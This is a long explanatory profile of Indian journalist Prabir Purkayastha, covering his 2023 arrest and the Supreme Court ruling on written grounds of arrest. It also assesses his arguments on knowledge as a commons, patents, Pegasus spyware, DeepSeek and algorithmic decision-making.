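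Newslaundry (2024) reports that a Delhi court took cognisance of the charge sheet on 30 April 2024, formally accepting the case for judicial consideration. The judge set 31 May for arguments on whether to frame charges, which must happen before a trial. Alt News described the case as still pending in June 2026.

### The arrest of 3 October 2023

The police arrested Purkayastha at 5.45 p.m. on 3 October 2023, after raids on his home and office. The Supreme Court's judgment of 15 May 2024, *Prabir Purkayastha versus State (NCT of Delhi)* (2024 INSC 414), gives the fullest account of what the police did next. Justice Sandeep Mehta wrote it for himself and Justice B.R. Gavai.

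The police had 24 hours to bring Purkayastha before a judge and ask for his remand, an order that sends an arrested person into custody. His lawyer, Arshdeep Khurana, had come to the police station that evening, and the investigating officer had his phone number. The police took Purkayastha to the judge's home before six the next morning without calling Khurana. They brought another lawyer, Umakant Kataria, whom Purkayastha had not hired. The judge signed an order for seven days in police custody and wrote the time on it as 6 a.m.

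At about 6.46 the police contacted a relative of Purkayastha's, who told his lawyer, Khurana, at around seven. The police then sent Khurana the remand application over WhatsApp. He returned a written objection, but it made no difference because his client was already in custody. He did not get a copy of the FIR until late on 5 October.

The remand order nevertheless recorded that the judge had heard Khurana by telephone. Mehta noticed that the lines about Khurana were in a finer script than the rest and concluded that somebody had added them later. He allowed that the judge might have done so in good faith after speaking to Khurana, but he wrote that the police had made "a blatant attempt to circumvent the due process of law".

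### Why the Supreme Court freed him

Article 22(1) of India's constitution requires the police to tell an arrested person the grounds of arrest "as soon as may be", and gives that person the right to a lawyer of his choice. It does not require the grounds to be in writing. The Supreme Court added that requirement in *Pankaj Bansal*, a money-laundering case decided on 3 October 2023, the day Purkayastha was arrested. The judges pointed out that if an officer only reads the grounds aloud, the two sides may later disagree about whether it happened. A person under the shock of arrest is also unlikely to remember several pages well enough to instruct a lawyer or apply for bail.

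The government argued that *Pankaj Bansal* did not apply because another bench had held that it covered only later arrests, and because the court had not put the text online until late on 4 October, after the remand. Mehta replied that the court had delivered the judgment on 3 October, the day before the remand, and dismissed the point about the website as conjecture. This is the least satisfying part of his reasoning, since an officer can hardly follow a judgment he cannot read. But the police did not need *Pankaj Bansal* to know that Purkayastha had a right to his own lawyer, and they kept that lawyer away.

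The government's other legal arguments were weaker. It claimed that the PMLA and the UAPA had different rules on arrest, but both laws use the same wording for the duty to inform a person of the grounds. It also pointed out that the constitution does not require written grounds even for preventive detention, in which the state holds a person without charge, as it had held Purkayastha in 1975. Mehta cited decisions from 1962 and 1981 in which the court had required written grounds for such detentions. He saw no reason to give less protection to a person accused of a crime.

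The remaining question was whether the police had given Purkayastha the grounds of arrest in writing. The Delhi High Court had found that they were in his arrest memo, the form that the police fill in when they take someone into custody. Mehta disagreed and distinguished the reasons for an arrest from the grounds, a distinction for which lawyers now cite the case. The memo listed five reasons: to prevent further offences, investigate properly, protect the evidence, protect witnesses, and make sure that he came to court. These could apply to anyone. The grounds are the facts that led the police to arrest a particular person, who needs them to argue for release. The memo contained no such facts, and although the remand application might have contained some, the police sent it after the judge had signed the order.

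Finally, the government argued that the charge sheet had cured any defect. Mehta held that a later charge sheet could not make an unconstitutional arrest valid. He declared the arrest and remand invalid and ordered Purkayastha's release.

The court did not decide whether Purkayastha was guilty. Mehta declined to examine the allegations and wrote that nothing in the judgment was a comment on the merits of the case. Mehta would have released Purkayastha unconditionally, but because a charge sheet had since been filed, Purkayastha had to provide bail and bonds that satisfied the trial court. He left jail the same day.

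He had spent 225 days in Delhi's Rohini jail. He told Betwa Sharma (2026), in *‘You Don’t Commit Yourself To Either Hope Or Despair’*, that the barracks held two to three times as many men as they should, so when one sleeper turned over, his neighbour had to turn too. He and other political prisoners met to discuss medieval and colonial history, which they considered a safe subject. He found Rohini harsher than the jail he had known in the 1970s, but he found the Emergency more uncertain, because this time he could at least go to court.

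NewsClick has not recovered. Purkayastha told Alt News that 75 to 80 people, including freelancers, lost work because of the cases, and that investigators had seized journalists' phones and computers several times.

### The rule since 2024

Mehta had written that the right to written grounds extends to "any other offence(s)", but his case concerned the UAPA, so whether the right covered ordinary crimes could still be disputed. The Supreme Court settled this on 6 November 2025 in *Mihir Rajesh Shah v. State of Maharashtra*. It applied the rule to all offences and required the police to hand over the written grounds at least two hours before bringing the person to a magistrate for remand. Under that rule, the officers who took Purkayastha to the judge's home before six in the morning would have had to give him the grounds before four.

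## How did he come to write about technology and AI, and what does he argue?

Purkayastha came to AI through a much older argument about who should own knowledge. In the introduction to *Knowledge as Commons*, his 2023 essay collection, he writes that a love of science and technology drew him into the people's science movement and the free software movement. The economist Venkatesh Athreya quotes the passage in a review for Frontline. Free software comes with a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and share it. The Leaflet, a legal news site that carried his columns in 2020 and 2021, describes him as president of the Free Software Movement of India (FSMI). In October 2016 FSMI posted a statement against software patents. It also posted its answers to the telecom regulator on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

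He was already working on the wider question by January 2008, when he wrote a background paper with Satyajit Rath and Amit Sengupta for a Delhi workshop on treating science as a commons. He developed the idea in an essay, *Knowledge and Science as Commons*, whose closing claim reappears almost word for word in the 2023 book. The book's central argument therefore dates from about 2008.

In between, he applied it to current events. In December 2020 he attacked the publishers Elsevier and Wiley over access to research papers, and in 2021 he wrote about COVID vaccines and spyware. Globetrotter, a syndication service, lists ten of his columns from November 2022 to November 2025. They cover climate talks, nuclear weapons, Boeing's crashes, a chip deal with the American company Micron and the US–China trade war, but none is about AI.

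LeftWord Books published *Knowledge as Commons* in Delhi shortly before his arrest, and Monthly Review Press brought out an American edition in 2024. Besides patents, its 11 essays cover Indian telecoms and the left's role in Indian science. Athreya admires the book, but Kevin Crane, reviewing it for the British socialist site Counterfire, found it a "mixed bag", with good ideas lost in too much detail, and less focused than its title suggests.

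### The case for a knowledge commons

Knowledge does not wear out with use, unlike a village's common pasture, which too many cattle can ruin. An engineer who uses the theory of gravitation leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Digital technology makes the same true of books, music and software, because one more copy costs almost nothing.

Patents and copyright make this plentiful resource scarce. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works, and copyright gives an author control over copies. Purkayastha compares both to the enclosure of common land, when landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared. The owner of a patent or copyright can then collect rent, meaning income from controlling access to something rather than producing it. In MR Online's *Intellectual Property, Knowledge Monopoly, and the Rent Economy* (2023),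 an extract from the book, he gives the example of the iPhone, saying that Apple gets about 31 per cent of the profits from a sale, while Foxconn, which makes the phone, gets less than 2 per cent. But part of Apple's share pays for designing the phone and writing its software, so not all of it is rent.

For much of the twentieth century, universities did science with public money and published the results, while companies developed technology and patented it. Purkayastha argues that this division broke down as science and technology merged, since a discovery in genetics can now quickly become a drug or a seed. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 also allowed American universities to patent what they discovered with federal money. In his account, the public therefore pays for the risky early research and pays again when a company that bought the patent sells the product.

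The best evidence he cites is a 2018 finding by Ekaterina Galkina Cleary and colleagues that the US government's National Institutes of Health had helped fund published research connected with every one of the 210 new drugs American regulators approved between 2010 and 2016. This shows that drug companies depend on public science, but not that the public paid for most of the work, because companies usually still had to turn the research into a drug and test it on patients. He also repeats Fortune magazine's claim that the Act caused American spending on prescription drugs to rise from $12 billion in 1980 to $179 billion in 2003. The increase is weak evidence against the Act, since an ageing population and a larger choice of drugs would have raised spending anyway.

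He concludes that society should hold knowledge in common, so that nobody can exclude others from using it. He makes an exception for traditional knowledge, such as a community's understanding of medicinal plants, which he wants the community to own collectively so that drug companies cannot take it. The exception is understandable, but it fits awkwardly with his starting point that using knowledge does not diminish it, because a community that stops outsiders from using a remedy also creates scarcity.

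Free software shows how a commons can work in practice. A programmer automatically owns the copyright in new code and could use it to forbid copying. The GNU General Public License instead lets everyone copy and change the code, provided that anyone who distributes a modified version offers it on the same terms. A company can sell the software, but it cannot distribute an improved version as its private property. This arrangement, known as copyleft, uses copyright law to prevent enclosure.

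Purkayastha acknowledges that copyleft is not enough outside software. Copyright protects the text of a program or a book, while a patent can cover the idea behind a machine or a drug, and it binds even someone who thinks of the idea independently. Scientists who want to share an invention therefore have to publish it before anyone patents it, or patent it themselves and license it on terms similar to copyleft. CAMBIA, an Australian institute, has tried the licensing approach with tools for genetically modifying plants.

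### Do inventors need patents?

The standard objection is that patents exist because copying is cheap. Inventing something can take years and a great deal of money. If competitors can copy the result immediately, they can sell it for less because they have no research costs to recover, and few people will invest in the next invention.

Purkayastha's main reply comes from the history of the steam engine. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. While the patent was in force, Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year. In the thirty years after it expired, Britain added more than 4,000 a year, and between 1810 and 1835 fuel efficiency rose about fivefold. Engineers at the Cornish tin and copper mines achieved much of this by publishing their engines' performance in a shared journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, so that everyone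 could adopt the best designs.

The Cornish engineers show that people can innovate quickly while sharing what they learn. The comparison with Watt's years is less reliable, because demand for engines and the quality of metalworking were also rising. Purkayastha is also wrong that Richard Trevithick and the others who improved on Watt did not file patents. Trevithick patented a high-pressure engine in 1802, although he left his later Cornish pumping engine unpatented. The mine owners also had a reason to pay for improvements without selling engines, because better engines burned less coal.

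He also cites a calculation by James Bessen and Michael Meurer, two American researchers, that patent lawsuits in the United States cost $16 billion in 1999, about twice what patents earned. Software patents did especially badly. But almost two-thirds of the earnings went to drug and chemical companies, and Purkayastha accepts that medicines are the exception.

Purkayastha accepts that inventors should be paid. Governments could award prizes for useful inventions, or let anyone use an invention in return for a royalty. Either would reward the inventor without a monopoly, but someone would have to decide how much the invention was worth, which a patent leaves to the market.

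Medicines are the hardest case for his argument because clinical trials are expensive and most candidate drugs fail. He answers that drug companies already hire contractors to run their trials, and that a publicly funded body could do the same and make the results free to everyone. He cites partnerships that he says have cut the cost of discovering a drug to less than $50 million, from the $500 million that large companies claim. Public funding would remove the monopoly, but taxpayers would have to pay for the trials, including those of drugs that fail. His case is strong for software but much less certain for drugs, unless governments will spend far more upfront.

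He has a stronger argument about who gets medicines once they exist. The Wire's *Keeping the global struggle alive for freeing up the commons*, a review of the book, recalls that patients in poor countries went without AIDS drugs for years because the drugs were too expensive. India's earlier patent law did not recognise product patents, so Indian companies could make the same drug by a different process. The review also blames the unequal supply of COVID vaccines on companies' refusal to share knowledge. That cannot be the whole explanation. Purkayastha's own column of May 2021 was headlined "India: World's Biggest Producer Fails to Vaccinate its People", and a country with that many vaccine factories lacked more than knowledge.

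### Pegasus and cyberweapons

In his writing on surveillance, Purkayastha worries about a kind of knowledge that spreads too easily. On 24 July 2021 he published *Pegasus and Cyberweapon Threats in the Age of Smartphones* in The Leaflet, about spyware from the Israeli company NSO. Seventeen news organisations had just investigated a list of about 50,000 phone numbers belonging to possible targets, including journalists, activists and 14 heads of state or government. Purkayastha reported that 85 per cent of the phones they examined showed signs of hacking. Only some people on the list agreed to have their phones tested, so the figure does not apply to all 50,000.

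He explained that Pegasus could infect a phone through a missed WhatsApp call, without the owner touching anything. It could then switch on the microphone and camera. Encrypted messaging was no defence, because the spyware read messages on the phone itself, where the owner reads and types them.

Indian ministers said there had been "no unauthorised interception". Purkayastha replied that they had not said whether the government had bought Pegasus and authorised its use against Indians. But his main argument was about how governments' hacking skills and tools spread to others. Former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit founded NSO and brought a state's hacking skills into the private market. Tools also spread through leaks. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from America's National Security Agency, and others soon used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya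 attacks, which disabled computers around the world.

Edward Snowden, who had exposed the NSA's mass surveillance, wanted to halt the spyware trade. Purkayastha thought this did not go far enough, because governments would go on developing the same tools. He wanted them to give up cyberweapons, and noted that Microsoft had called for a treaty in 2017, as Russia and China had done earlier.

A treaty on cyberweapons would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government can write code in secret and copy it in seconds. Russia's support for a treaty doesn't prove restraint either, since the American and British governments blamed NotPetya on its military. A ban on sales would be narrower but easier to check, because companies such as NSO need customers and export licences.

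### DeepSeek, chips and data centres

His most substantial article on AI is *DeepSeek's Deep Shock to the US AI Behemoths*, which People's Democracy published on 16 February 2025 and NewsClick also carried. DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, had released two models that he judged equal to the best American ones. One of them, R1, was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. He wrote that DeepSeek had built a model in two months for under $6 million, and that its costs were 3 to 5 per cent of its American rivals'. DeepSeek had used H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules on exports to China.

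The price was misleading because it covered only the final training run of the other model, V3, at an assumed rent for the chips, and left out earlier experiments, salaries and hardware purchases. Purkayastha also wrote that Nvidia had lost nearly $600 million in market value in a day. The actual loss was $589 billion, according to Stokel-Walker (2025) in *Will China’s DeepSeek liberate AI from US tech giants?*. DeepSeek had still found a much cheaper way to train a strong model, which was enough to support his broader argument.

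He concluded that "technology sanctions don't work", and added that they had not stopped India's nuclear and space programmes. *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, partly supports him. It finds that American controls kept the most advanced chips from China but failed to hold back its AI. It leaves open whether limits on the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, could still have some effect.

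The best reply to Purkayastha is that the export controls DeepSeek faced had gaps. Nvidia's H800 chip was legal to export until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, and a column in ThePrint argues that the original rules had loopholes and that Nvidia chips were diverted to DeepSeek. Purkayastha had also described DeepSeek as a company with no previous achievements in technology, but Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told a congressional committee in 2025 that it "did not come out of nowhere". DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that sanctions did not stop China, but it cannot show how much faster China would have moved without them. Purkayastha expected the rivalry to last, and after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, he wrote that the meeting might have brought only temporary relief in the trade war.

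His forecasts about the industry have been less accurate. He expected a major correction in Nvidia's share price and asked whether the world still needed huge data centres, such as those in OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. He compared them to the rooms full of IBM machines that the personal computer made obsolete. Seven months later, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), Nvidia committed up to $100 billion to OpenAI for new data centres, and OpenAI agreed to fill them with millions of Nvidia's chips. New Left Review reports that by 2026 Goldman Sachs put the cost of planned data centres at $5.3 trillion, and Nvidia's chief executive put it at $9.5 trillion or more.

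Purkayastha assumed that cheaper AI would need less computing power. But companies with large data centres can use the same efficient methods to train bigger models, and people use AI more as it gets cheaper. He could still be right that the industry is building too much. Takshashila warns that when a chipmaker finances its customers, its sales to them can make demand look stronger than it is.

He also hoped DeepSeek had reduced the threat of a rapid rise in American greenhouse gas emissions, because fewer data centres would burn less natural gas. Madras Courier's *Why The Data Centre Bubble Is A Disaster Waiting To Happen* describes more than fifty gas turbines running without permits in Mississippi in June 2026 to power a single AI complex, Colossus 2.

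The article is closest to his earlier work when he praises DeepSeek for releasing its models under an open licence. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own servers. But DeepSeek's MIT licence is not copyleft, so a company can build a closed product on the model and share nothing. DeepSeek also kept its training data private, so others cannot rebuild the model exactly, although Purkayastha suggested they could. DeepSeek is a good example of invention without exclusive rights, but it depended on money from its founder's investment business.

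Purkayastha rejected Indian technology executive Nandan Nilekani's advice that India should use AI models and leave others to build them. His position follows from his long-standing case for technological self-reliance. He did not say in the article how India should build its own models or who should pay for them.

### Algorithms, work and uncontrolled AI

In *Machines (algorithms) are already deciding our future*, a shortened version of a NewsClick article, Purkayastha argues that people should worry less about superintelligent robots than about the software that already makes decisions about their lives. His examples include decisions about who gets a job, a loan or a college place, and how long a convicted person spends in prison.

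Serious cases have since occurred in India. According to the Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India*, a family-identity database in the state of Haryana marked living people as dead and cut off their benefits. In Telangana, a system that matched records from different databases wrongly denied thousands of people subsidised food.

These cases confirm that crude systems can do great harm when officials trust them. They have little bearing on whether far more capable systems could escape human control, and both dangers could be real. In the DeepSeek article, Purkayastha wrote that artificial general intelligence, a machine counterpart to biological intelligence, was "not as close" as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested. He gave no date and no argument. He also doubted that chatbots could be extended much further to produce new insights. That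 judgement now looks poor, because chatbots run on reasoning models far stronger than R1.

He does not appear to have published anything on who should own the data that AI models learn from, or on how many jobs AI will replace. NewsClick's *AI* discusses both subjects. It proposes requiring companies to publish any dataset they build from public sources, and creating a labour bureau to protect the people whose work trains the models. But an IT worker wrote it, and the site presents the views as the writer's own.
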